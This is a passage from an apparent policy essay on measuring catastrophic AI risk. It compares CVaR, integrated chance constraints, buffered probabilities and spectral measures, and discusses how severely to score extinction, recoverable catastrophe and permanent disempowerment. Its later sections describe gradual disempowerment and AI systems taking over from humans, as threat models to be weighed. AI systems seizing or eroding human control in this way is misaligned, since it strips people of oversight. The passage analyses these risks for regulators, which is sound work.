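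For catastrophes, a simpler reply is that the loss scale for AI is already a judgment about how bad each outcome is. A bank's losses are measured in money, so if a large loss is disproportionately worse than a small one, the risk measure has to account for that. If four billion deaths are ten times as bad as two billion, the AI scale can give them ten times the score, and CVaR can then average the scores without anyone having to double them. This keeps the judgment in one visible place, but it makes the result depend heavily on the scale.

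### Integrated chance constraints

A regulator can also make severity count without choosing a tail level. The Dutch mathematician Willem Klein Haneveld proposed the integrated chance constraint, which Klein Haneveld (1986) set out in *On Integrated Chance Constraints*. It fixes a threshold x and limits the expected excess over it:

E[(L − x)⁺] ≤ b

If two futures are equally likely, one that overshoots the threshold by 95 uses 95 times as much of the allowance b as one that overshoots it by 1. Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk, in *Integrated chance constraints*, call such limits "quantitative alternatives" to ordinary chance constraints. Klein Haneveld, Streutker and van der Vlerk (2009), in *An ALM model for pension funds using integrated chance constraints*, used them as short-term risk limits for Dutch pension funds after the regulator developed new guidelines.

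The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is also based mainly on expected excess. A CVaR limit of c holds exactly when some x satisfies E[(L − x)⁺] ≤ (1 − α)(c − x). The CVaR limit is therefore an integrated chance constraint in which the developer may choose the threshold x, but a higher threshold reduces the allowance on the right-hand side. With a CVaR limit of 10 at the 99% level, the allowance at x = 0 is 0.1, and all three plans exceed it. At x = 5 the allowance is 0.05, and Plan C passes with an expected excess of 0.0475, while A has 0.095 and B has 0.855.

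Fixing the threshold removes that freedom. An integrated chance constraint with x = 0 is a limit on expected loss, so all 400 of C's recoverable catastrophes count toward that limit. With x = 5, none of them count, and only the chance of extinction matters. The regulator must decide openly which harms to include, whereas under CVaR this depends on how much of the tail worse outcomes already fill.

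### Turning CVaR back into a probability

Officials and engineers used to probability caps may find a score of 14.5 hard to interpret. The buffered probability of exceedance, which Rockafellar and Johannes Royset introduced in 2010 for the design of structures, expresses the same information as a percentage. For a threshold x, it is the probability of the tail whose average loss is exactly x. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) gives the rationale that probabilities are the inverse of quantiles, so if CVaR improves on quantiles, its inverse may improve on probabilities.

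With a threshold of 10, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | P(L > 10) | Buffered probability at 10 | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.45% | 14.5 |
| B | 0.9% | 9.05% | 90.5 |
| C | 0.05% | 0.95% | 9.75 |

For Plan C, the worst 0.95% of the distribution consists of a 0.05% chance of extinction and 0.9 percentage points of recoverable catastrophe. The average loss there is (0.05 × 100 + 0.9 × 5)/0.95 = 10.

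A 1% cap on the buffered probability at 10 allows C and rejects A and B, just as a CVaR limit of 10 at the 99% level does. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) notes that the two are always equivalent as constraints, and suggests that the buffered version is more natural for people who think in failure probabilities. They can rank plans differently when the aim is to minimize the score. At a threshold of 5, the buffered probabilities are 2.9% for A, 5% for C and 18.1% for B, so A scores best, although C has the lowest CVaR at the 99% level.

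Recent work on pensions uses the measure much as an AI regulator might. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) sets a "disaster level" of final wealth and looks for investment strategies with a low buffered probability of ending there.

The buffered probability needs careful labelling, however, because it can exceed the chance of a catastrophe. In engineering, the buffer consists of near-failures, such as a beam that almost gives way. The severity scale for AI catastrophe has large gaps, so the buffer can include futures in which nothing goes wrong. Plan A has a buffered probability of 1.45% but only a 1% chance of any catastrophe, so 0.45 percentage points of its tail are futures without one. Publishing 1.45% as the chance of a catastrophe would overstate that chance by nearly half.

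## Choosing how much of the tail to average

The CVaR scores so far have averaged the worst 1% of futures. Averaging the worst 5% instead puts Plan A ahead of Plan C. Averaging the worst 0.1% gives A and B the same score, just as VaR did. Anyone who wants to limit catastrophic risk with CVaR therefore has to justify their choice of the tail mass t, the share of probability included in the average.

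### Wide, narrow and intermediate tails

Suppose t is at least as large as a plan's total chance of catastrophe. Every bad future then lies in the tail, and futures with no loss fill the rest of it. The average over the tail is the expected loss divided by t:

CVaR = E(L)/t, if t ≥ P(L > 0)

If this holds for all the plans under comparison, CVaR ranks them exactly as expected loss does.

At the other extreme, t may be no larger than the chance of extinction. The tail then contains nothing but extinctions:

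CVaR = 100, if t ≤ P(L = 100)

A plan with a 1% chance of extinction and a plan with a 60% chance both score 100 at the 99% level.

Between these extremes, the tail holds all the extinctions and only some of the recoverable catastrophes. If p is the chance of extinction, extinctions make up a share p/t of the tail. Recoverable catastrophes, with a loss of 5, make up the rest:

CVaR = 5 + 95p/t, if P(L = 100) ≤ t ≤ P(L > 0)

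The three plans pass through these regimes at different points, so their order depends on the tail level.

| Tail level | Tail mass | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.9 | 18.1 | 5.0 | A, C, B |
| 99% | 1% | 14.5 | 90.5 | 9.75 | C, A, B |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 24 | 100 | 14.5 | C, A, B |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | C, then A and B tied |

Plans A and C swap ranks at a tail mass of 1.95%. Around that point, if t is the tail mass in percentage points, A scores 14.5/t and C scores 5 + 4.75/t. These are equal when 14.5 = 5t + 4.75, which gives t = 1.95 and a score of about 7.4 for both plans. B reaches the maximum score of 100 when the tail mass falls to 0.9%, and A reaches it at 0.1%.

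Only the intermediate regime offers anything that expected loss and the worst possible loss do not, but its benefit is limited on a scale with three outcomes. The formula contains the chance of extinction but not the chance of a recoverable catastrophe, so CVaR ranks plans in this regime by their chance of extinction alone. A CVaR limit of 10 at the 99% level amounts to a 0.053% cap on extinction for every plan with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. Plans with a total chance of catastrophe below 1% have some freedom to trade one harm for another, but only a plan with no chance of a recoverable catastrophe can reach the 0.1% ceiling found earlier. A scale with more grades of harm would let CVaR make finer distinctions.

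If only one kind of disaster is possible, as with the bond in the previous section, there is no intermediate regime. For an engineer's design that fails with probability P at a cost K, *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) gives the CVaR as K × min(P, t)/t, where t is the tail mass. With K = 100 and t = 1%, the CVaR rises from 0 to 100 as P rises from 0 to 1%, and then stays at 100.

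That plateau exists because extinction is a single outcome with its own lump of probability. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* points out that such lumps are common in practice because so many models work from a list of scenarios. The plateau isn't a problem for a pass-or-fail rule, since a plan that scores 100 fails any limit below 100. It matters when every available plan is dangerous, because a developer that cut the chance of extinction from 60% to 2% would get the same score at the 99% level.

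### What could justify a tail level

Most users of CVaR choose the level by convention. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) lists 95%, 99% and 99.9% as typical values, and the three plans rank differently at each. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses 95% and 99% as examples in applying VaR and CVaR to AI losses. Bank supervisors chose 97.5%, which would put A back in first place, with 5.8 against C's 6.9. In trading, people can observe the losses these levels describe, since a bank sees a one-in-a-hundred day two or three times a year, but there is no similar basis for applying 99% to a catastrophe that may happen once.

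A regulator could instead choose t to fit the event it fears. To separate extinction from lesser catastrophes, t should be larger than the chance of extinction and smaller than the chance of any catastrophe, but forecasters disagree about both chances. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% and the chance of any catastrophe at 0.5%, while another puts them at 10% and 30%. The first needs a t between 0.01% and 0.5% and the second needs one between 10% and 30%, so no single value suits both. With t at 1%, the first forecaster's score is the expected loss multiplied by 100, and the second's is 100 for almost any plan.

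This is circular, and letting each plan have its own t does not solve the problem. If t equalled each plan's own chance of catastrophe, CVaR would become the average severity of that plan's catastrophes. A developer could then improve its score by adding milder catastrophes, which would lower that average.

Attitudes to risk are a better starting point because people can have them before they see any estimates. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) studied how an insurer should spread its business across cloud providers whose outages cause claims. It concludes that the level is not "a purely technical parameter" and should follow from the insurer's appetite for risk, its solvency and its underwriting strategy. The best allocation changed only gradually as the level rose. But an insurer can shift its business a little at a time, while a government choosing between A and C has only two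 options, and its choice switches at 1.95%.

One could learn a regulator's attitude by asking about invented cases. Given the loss scale, a regulator who prefers A to C must want a tail mass above 1.95%, and further questions would narrow the range. CVaR could not then help with the choice between A and C, since the regulator's answer helped set t, but it could apply that judgment to plans nobody has compared yet. This method's weakness is that a fixed t represents different attitudes as the estimates change. Someone who picks 1% out of special concern for extinction ends up ranking plans by expected loss if every catastrophe turns out to be rarer than that.

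A regulator could also set the level t equal to the risk it is prepared to tolerate, such as t = 1% for a 1% cap on the chance of any catastrophe. Every plan that satisfies the cap then has a total chance of catastrophe no larger than t, so its CVaR is its expected loss divided by t. Adding a CVaR limit to the cap would therefore be the same as adding a limit on expected loss.

Setting t to the tolerated chance of extinction works better. If that is 0.1%, a plan scores 100 exactly when its chance of extinction is at least 0.1%. Below that point, p/t is the share of the allowance that the plan has used, as long as its total chance of catastrophe is at least 0.1%. Plan C has used half and scores 52.5. This choice of t doesn't depend on an estimate, so it isn't circular, and it makes the score easy to interpret. But the score then does little more than cap the chance of extinction and show how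 close each plan comes to the cap. A very low tolerance also makes the score useless for comparing plans. With t at one in a hundred million, the annual figure that Stuart Russell suggested, plans A, B and C all score 100.

Narrower tails are also harder to estimate, which gives statisticians another reason to prefer a particular level. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derive a bound on the error of a CVaR estimated from data with occasional extreme losses. The bound is inversely proportional to the tail mass t, so it is ten times as large for the worst 0.1% as for the worst 1%. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. For losses whose tails follow a power law, *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) gives a rough limit: N observations are generally too few to estimate CVaR for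 a tail mass below some constant divided by N. These results can help a bank decide how far into the tail to go, but they don't support any particular level for extinction caused by AI, because nobody has observed one.

### Averaging several tail levels

A regulator need not settle on one level. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, started from the fact that a weighted average of coherent risk measures is itself coherent, and mixed CVaRs at many levels. The result is a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of all the quantiles of loss:

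M(L) = ∫ φ(u) VaR_u(L) du, for u from 0 to 1

Acerbi proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when its weights φ(u) are never negative, never fall as the losses get worse, and integrate to one. CVaR meets these conditions because it gives equal weight to every quantile in the tail and none to the others. VaR fails because it puts all the weight on the quantile at the edge of the tail and none on the worse ones beyond it.

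Consider a measure that is half CVaR at 95% and half CVaR at 99.9%.

| Part of the distribution | Weight from the 95% half | Weight from the 99.9% half | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| Next 4.9% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Best 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Plan A, the worst 0.1% of outcomes are extinctions, which contribute 0.001 × 510 × 100 = 51. The 0.9% chance of a recoverable catastrophe adds 0.009 × 10 × 5 = 0.45.

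| Plan | CVaR at 95% | CVaR at 99.9% | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 100 | 51.45 |
| B | 18.1 | 100 | 59.05 |
| C | 5.0 | 52.5 | 28.75 |

The mixture distinguishes A from B, which CVaR at 99.9% alone does not. All of the difference comes from the half of the mixture that uses CVaR at 95%, and it is small. B scores only 15% worse than A, although its chance of extinction is nine times as high.

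Mixing levels also eases the problem of disputed probabilities, because plans can still differ in their CVaR over a wide tail when the narrow tail contains only extinctions. This particular mixture cannot separate plans once the chance of extinction exceeds 5%, because both halves then equal 100. Including expected loss removes this difficulty, because expected loss is CVaR over the whole distribution. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* mentions an objective of this kind, expected loss plus a multiple of CVaR.

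Including expected loss also makes the score respond to Plan C's recoverable catastrophes outside the worst 1%. If their total chance rose from 4% to 40%, an equal mixture of expected loss and CVaR at 99% would rise from 5.0 to 5.9. Acerbi similarly argues that an investor who wants to distinguish portfolios that differ only in their milder losses must give every part of the loss distribution a positive weight.

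### Who would choose the weights

Acerbi found that financial arguments don't single out one set of weights, and regarded any set that meets the three conditions as a legitimate attitude to risk. *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) explains that two investors with the same portfolio and forecasts can report different risks if one is more risk-averse. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), which uses spectral measures to train software agents, also treats the weights as the agent's preference. Setting the weights by preference is reasonable for investors, who bear their own losses. But most of the losses in an AI catastrophe would fall on people with no part in the decision, so a legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, has a better claim to set the weights than a developer does.

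Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the estimates for particular plans, because weights are easy to adjust to favour one plan. In the mixtures of CVaR at 95% and at 99.9% discussed earlier, C beats A unless the 95% part gets more than about 95.8% of the weight. An official who favoured A could choose a weight just above that and describe the result as a broad measure with a small allowance for extremes.

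Summarising the mixture by a single level would not make the choice easier to inspect. In *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, Van Beesten (2024) looks for a number to describe how risk-averse such a mixture is, on the same scale as CVaR's tail level. He concludes that there is "no uniquely compelling" way to combine the mixture's levels, and defines a family of ways. A simple average of the two levels gives the half-and-half mixture a degree of 97.45%, and CVaR at that level would rank A first. Another method in the family, which puts more weight on the more cautious part, gives 99.8%, where CVaR would rank C first, as the mixture does.

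Van Beesten also suggests a way to choose weights. The user states how cautiously to treat several standard kinds of loss, some with a fixed maximum and others with long tails, then fits the weights to those answers. The answers have to be consistent with one another, so the procedure can expose confused preferences, but it still requires someone with the authority to answer.

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. If, for every size of loss, one plan is no more likely than another to exceed it, every spectral measure scores that plan at least as well. Plan A meets this condition against Plan B, and a spectral measure scores them equally only if it puts all its weight on the worst 0.1%. Neither A nor C meets the condition against the other, because C has a lower chance of extinction but a higher chance of catastrophe. The weights therefore affect the ranking only when the choice between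 plans involves a trade-off between kinds of harm.

### When the average loss is infinite

Averaging requires the losses in the tail to have a finite average. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews evidence that the best-fitting models of some disasters have no finite average. In these models, the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as 1/x^k, where k is the tail index. If k is 1 or less, losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink, so the average is infinite. Published estimates of k are between 0.6 and 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics.

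With such a model, even the expected loss is infinite, so CVaR is infinite no matter how much of the tail it averages. A spectral measure is also infinite, because its weights can't decrease as losses get worse. VaR stays finite, and Chen and Wang consider it one of the more useful measures for these models.

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a related problem about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. Its argument runs as follows:

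1. Future consumption depends on a quantity whose spread nobody knows, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.
2. People learn about the spread from a finite number of observations, so some doubt always remains. Averaging over that doubt fattens the tail. A normal distribution, for example, becomes a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the size of the loss.
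3. As consumption approaches zero, an extra unit of it becomes more valuable, and this value rises faster than the probability falls.
4. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

The infinite quantity in Weitzman's result is the amount of present consumption society would give up for one more certain unit in the future, not the average loss. But if relative risk aversion, the measure of how sharply people dislike low consumption, is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value. A CVaR of lost welfare would then be infinite for every policy that left the fat tail in place, so it could not rank those policies.

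Nordhaus (2010) replied that the result holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds some of the criticisms weak. For instance, critics had pointed out that an infinite price for the first unit of consumption sent to the future does not oblige society to send everything, because the price becomes finite once the future has some guaranteed consumption. Millner answers that climate policy offers no such guarantee. But he accepts the objection to Weitzman's utility function, since other reasonable functions keep expected welfare finite even when the tail is fat.

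The most direct reply for CVaR is that the losses have a maximum. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, note that a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Data from past wars may look like a sample from a distribution with an infinite mean, because no war has come near that limit, but the true mean and CVaR are finite. They give a method for estimating the mean and CVaR from the data and the known maximum. The scale used for Plans A, B and C also has a maximum score, 100.

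A maximum makes CVaR finite, but the CVaR may depend heavily on where the maximum is set. Suppose the chance of a disaster killing more than x people is 1/√x, up to some maximum. The VaR at 99% is 10,000 deaths for any maximum above that. If the maximum is the current world population, about 8 billion, the CVaR at 99% is about 18 million deaths. Counting extinction as a hundred times as many deaths, to allow for people who would otherwise have lived later, raises the CVaR to about 179 million. Chen and Wang warn that adding bounds to infinite-mean models can give misleading results.

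Weitzman had the same worry about his own bound, a floor under consumption based on what society would pay to reduce its chance of destruction. The floor depends on how highly society values its survival, which nobody knows. If that value is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. With risk aversion of 2, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% makes an extra unit of consumption at the floor a hundred times as valuable.

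A regulator who wants a finite CVaR therefore has to bound society's loss directly, by deciding how many times worse extinction is than a catastrophe from which people recover. No choice of tail level can replace that judgment. Assuming that each person's loss is bounded is not enough. Millner shows that when society adds up the preferences of people who differ in their aversion to risk, the total loss can still be unbounded, because a tiny minority of extremely cautious people can dominate the sum.

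## Putting numbers on extinction, disempowerment and recoverable catastrophe

To apply a probability cap, a regulator only has to rank outcomes from best to worst (an ordinal scale). Officials who cap the chance of anything worse than a recoverable catastrophe must agree that extinction is worse, but not on how much worse. This ranking is also enough to compare plans by VaR, because changing the outcomes' scores without changing their order doesn't affect how the plans rank.

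CVaR averages losses, so it needs a cardinal scale, on which ratios of differences are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but a rise from 0°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 0°C to 10°C on both scales. The worked example's values of 0 for no catastrophe and 100 for extinction are similarly arbitrary. Given those values, assigning 5 to a recoverable catastrophe is a substantive claim that it is one-twentieth as bad as extinction, relative to no catastrophe.

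### What the score of 5 decides

If r is the score of a recoverable catastrophe, with extinction still at 100, Plans A and C compare as follows.

| r | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, C | CVaR at 99%, A | CVaR at 99%, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 10.09 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 10.9 | 5.95 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.250 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 0.280 | 0.850 | 28 | 24 |
| 80 | 0.820 | 3.250 | 82 | 81 |

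C's chance of extinction is 0.05 percentage points lower than A's, and its chance of recoverable catastrophe is 3.1 points higher. C therefore has the lower expected loss when r is below about 1.6 (0.05 × 100 / 3.1), and A has the lower expected loss when r is above that. C has the lower CVaR at the 99% level for every value of r below 100, because at that level CVaR ranks the two plans by their chance of extinction alone.

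CVaR therefore requires less precise scores than expected loss does for this comparison, but not for checking a plan against a limit. With a CVaR limit of 10, Plan C passes if r is 5 and fails if r is 5.3.

### Deaths and dollars

The simplest scale counts deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, a score of 5 means 400 million deaths, and the switching point of 1.6 means about 130 million. A pandemic with Covid-19's toll of about 7 million would score 0.09, and expected loss would then favour Plan C. But this scale gives no weight to permanent disempowerment that kills nobody, and it treats the last billion deaths like any other billion, although they would end the species.

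A regulator that puts a price on lives can add economic damage to the total. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

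In Jones's model, a representative person decides how much income to give up over ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of that period. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Valuing a life at $5 million reduces the best figure to 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

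These results support spending on AI safety, but they are of little help in comparing extinction with lesser disasters. If every death has the same price, then losses in dollars are proportional to the number of deaths, apart from the economic damage. The price is also estimated from people's choices about small risks, and nobody with an ordinary income could pay $10 million to escape certain death.

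Jones's treatment of future people matters more for severity. The baseline gives them no weight. A variant adds one future generation, equal in number to the people alive now, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. This triples the loss from extinction and raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP. If a recoverable catastrophe leaves that future generation unharmed, the catastrophe's score in the worked example falls from 5 to about 1.7, just above the threshold below which C has a lower expected loss than A. Counting a second such generation lowers the score to 1, which is below that threshold.

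### Extinction compared with abundance

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, value the outcomes of transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The best outcome is "cornucopia", where AI takes over decisions but shares human goals, and the economy grows by perhaps 30% a year. Without an AI takeover, it grows by 1.75%. Each person's utility depends on consumption:

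u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Death has a utility of zero, the same as living at the minimum.

They ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept in exchange for the prospect of cornucopia. With future utility discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept about 45% if θ is 1 and about one in 100,000 if θ is 2, the value they consider more realistic. At θ = 2, utility can never exceed 1 however rich people become, so cornucopia adds little to a life that is already comfortable.

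The highest extinction risk a planner would accept can also serve as a severity score, on a scale where cornucopia is 0 and extinction is 100. If a planner would accept at most a 45% risk of extinction to get cornucopia instead of ordinary growth, ordinary growth scores 45. At θ = 2, it scores only about 0.001.

That second score depends on how far current consumption is above the minimum, the level at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner's results correspond to a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, which is hard to believe if the minimum is a subsistence level. At 50 times the minimum, their formula gives ordinary growth a score of about 1.1, and the planner would accept a 1.1% risk of extinction instead of 0.001%.

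Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their probability of "doom", but they treat every doomed future as extinction in their welfare calculations. Under their utility function, which depends only on consumption, however, a powerless humanity that remained as rich as people are today, with ordinary growth, would lose almost nothing at θ = 2. Anyone who thinks losing control is itself a grave harm needs a scale that includes more than consumption.

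### The value of the lost future

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end everything that might have followed. On a scale from 0 for peace to 100 for extinction, his view puts a war that kills 99% of people below 50.

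How far a recoverable catastrophe scores below extinction depends on how many people could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives. If extinction means losing that many, a catastrophe that kills 400 million people without reducing the number who live later scores 0.000004.

A much shorter future would change the ranking. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia in the next hundred years at one in six. If extinction alone were that likely in every century, humanity would last six centuries on average. With about 10 billion births a century, extinction would then mean the loss of about 68 billion lives, including those of people alive now, and 400 million deaths would score 0.6. Plan C would have the lowest expected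 loss.

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* examines 20 combinations of future risk and growth in value. The value of reducing existential risk is finite in all of them and enormous only in some, each of which rests on many assumptions. Anyone who gives extinction an extreme score therefore needs to defend the particular future that the score assumes.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

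Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe to include more than extinction. Bostrom's definition also covers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development, and Ord's is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds "potential" hard to define precisely. If it means the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys none of it, since the best future could still happen.

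Greaves prefers a definition in terms of expected value. In simplified form, an event K is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given K) > a × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and a is a large fraction, for which Greaves considers both 90% and 50% reasonable. Both sides are differences in value, so the definition needs no natural zero point for value. Dividing the left side by the bracketed term gives K's badness as a share of extinction's, which is the severity score CVaR needs. A cap on existential catastrophe needs only a judgment about whether that share exceeds a.

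How bad the future looks "given K" depends on what K reveals as well as what it causes. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Discovering the truth would make the future look far worse but would cause none of the harm. Greaves therefore favours counting only what an event causes. Similarly, a minor AI accident might reveal that widely used systems are much harder to control than anyone thought. That would be terrible news, but the accident would deserve a low score, and a lower one still if it led developers to take more care.

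A regulator must also decide whether to score an event by its expected loss or by its final outcome. Suppose a plan has a 4% chance of leading to a dictatorship, which is equally likely to be permanent, with a loss of 100, or to end in recovery, with a loss of 5. If the regulator scores the dictatorship by its expected loss, 52.5, the plan's CVaR at the 99% level is also 52.5. If the regulator scores final outcomes, the plan has a 2% chance of a loss of 100, which fills the worst 1%, so its CVaR is 100. The plan's expected loss is the same under both methods. To compare plans by CVaR, a regulator has to use the same method for all of them.

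### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. They replaced the 99% with 80%, to make recovery more plausible, and "nuclear war" with "a catastrophe". Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Some participants read only these descriptions, while others also read either a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, or a description of a very long and happy future for the survivors' descendants.

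The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% the greater one.

| Group | Bare description | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | not asked | 95% |

The question tests a cardinal scale because it compares differences. Someone who judges the second step greater gives the 80% catastrophe a score below 50. But the question provides only that one comparison, so it doesn't determine whether a catastrophe that kills 5% of people should score 5 or 0.5.

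Schubert and colleagues also investigated why so few people chose the second step. Among the British participants, 47% chose that step when the catastrophe caused sterility instead of death, and 44% did when the victims were zebras. The researchers conclude that people usually focus on the victims' immediate suffering and overlook the lost future. In the American sample, the effect of sterility was smaller and not statistically significant.

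The answers given after the reminder are the best guide for a regulator. Participants should know about the chance of recovery, because it is part of what makes a catastrophe recoverable. The third version describes a happy future that nobody can promise. After the reminder, the British public split evenly around 50, and a majority of Americans were above it.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that about 70% of participants in both the United States and China thought extinction within roughly a century would be bad, but it did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction. In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20%, or 9.5% among people who had first considered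 a risk to a city of one million. Yet the two groups gave extinction the same priority against healthcare, education and other issues. Surveys are a weak basis for a legal severity scale if people's answers change this easily and have so little effect on their priorities.

### How bad is permanent disempowerment?

Permanent disempowerment is the hardest of the three classes to score, because people use the term for very different futures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how it could happen without a sudden AI takeover:

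1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people in these roles with AI.
3. The institutions then have less reason to serve people, much as governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. If people come to depend on state payments, for example, the state gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

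Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and materials. They argue that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chooses. They also think disempowerment could lead to extinction.

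Two judgments largely determine the score. Let q be the chance that disempowerment ends in extinction, and c the score of a disempowered future in which people survive. The overall score, judged by prospects, is

d = 100q + (1 − q)c

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans would be unlikely to survive for long after losing power, which implies a high q. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% would get a d of 52.5, even if they thought surviving without power was no worse than a recoverable catastrophe.

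Others disagree mainly about c. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to AI that shares human goals could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. *Levels of Doom* observes that many people already feel both powerless and content, and so see little difference between disempowerment and a good future. It sets a higher standard itself, requiring that people be free to become as capable as the AIs, with no permanent limit on their abilities. Greaves's impartial standpoint could also support a low score, because much of the future's value would survive if the AIs that took over were conscious and lived well, or created many beings who did. A permanent dictatorship that kept most people in misery would score far higher.

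*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms behind gradual disempowerment. Such objections affect the probability of the outcome, not its score.

Now suppose that the 0.1% chance of extinction in Plan A and the 0.9% chance in Plan B are chances of disempowerment instead. Plan C still has a 0.05% chance of extinction and a CVaR of 9.75.

| Score of disempowerment | CVaR at 99%, A | CVaR at 99%, B | Order, best first |
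|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 | A, B, C |
| 25 | 7.0 | 23.0 | A, C, B |
| 52.5 | 9.75 | 47.75 | A and C tied, then B |
| 75 | 12.0 | 68.0 | C, A, B |
| 100 | 14.5 | 90.5 | C, A, B |

A has a lower CVaR than C at the 99% level only if disempowerment is less than 52.5% as bad as extinction. This threshold is close to half because A's chance of disempowerment is twice C's chance of extinction. It depends little on r, the score for a recoverable catastrophe, rising from 50% at r = 0 to 55% at r = 10. Officials using CVaR to choose between A and C therefore only need to judge whether disempowerment is more or less than about half as bad as extinction. A has the lower expected loss unless they think disempowerment is more than twice as bad as extinction.

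The disagreement is easier to handle if a regulator scores comfortable and oppressive disempowerment separately. Forecasters can then argue about which is more likely, and a developer whose plan leads only to the comfortable kind gets credit for it.

### Aversion to catastrophe as such

A society might also dislike large disasters out of proportion to the number of deaths. The certain loss of 100 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 both have an expected toll of 100 deaths, and someone who prefers the certain loss is averse to catastrophe. Using CVaR builds in a strong aversion of this kind. At the 99% level, with loss measured in deaths, CVaR is 100 for the certain loss and 10,000 for the gamble.

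The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this attitude can conflict with fairness. Suppose a policy makes one of two people certain to die and the other certain to live. A fairer policy gives each an independent 50% risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but now there is a 25% chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the fairer policy therefore accepts a greater chance of the worse disaster.

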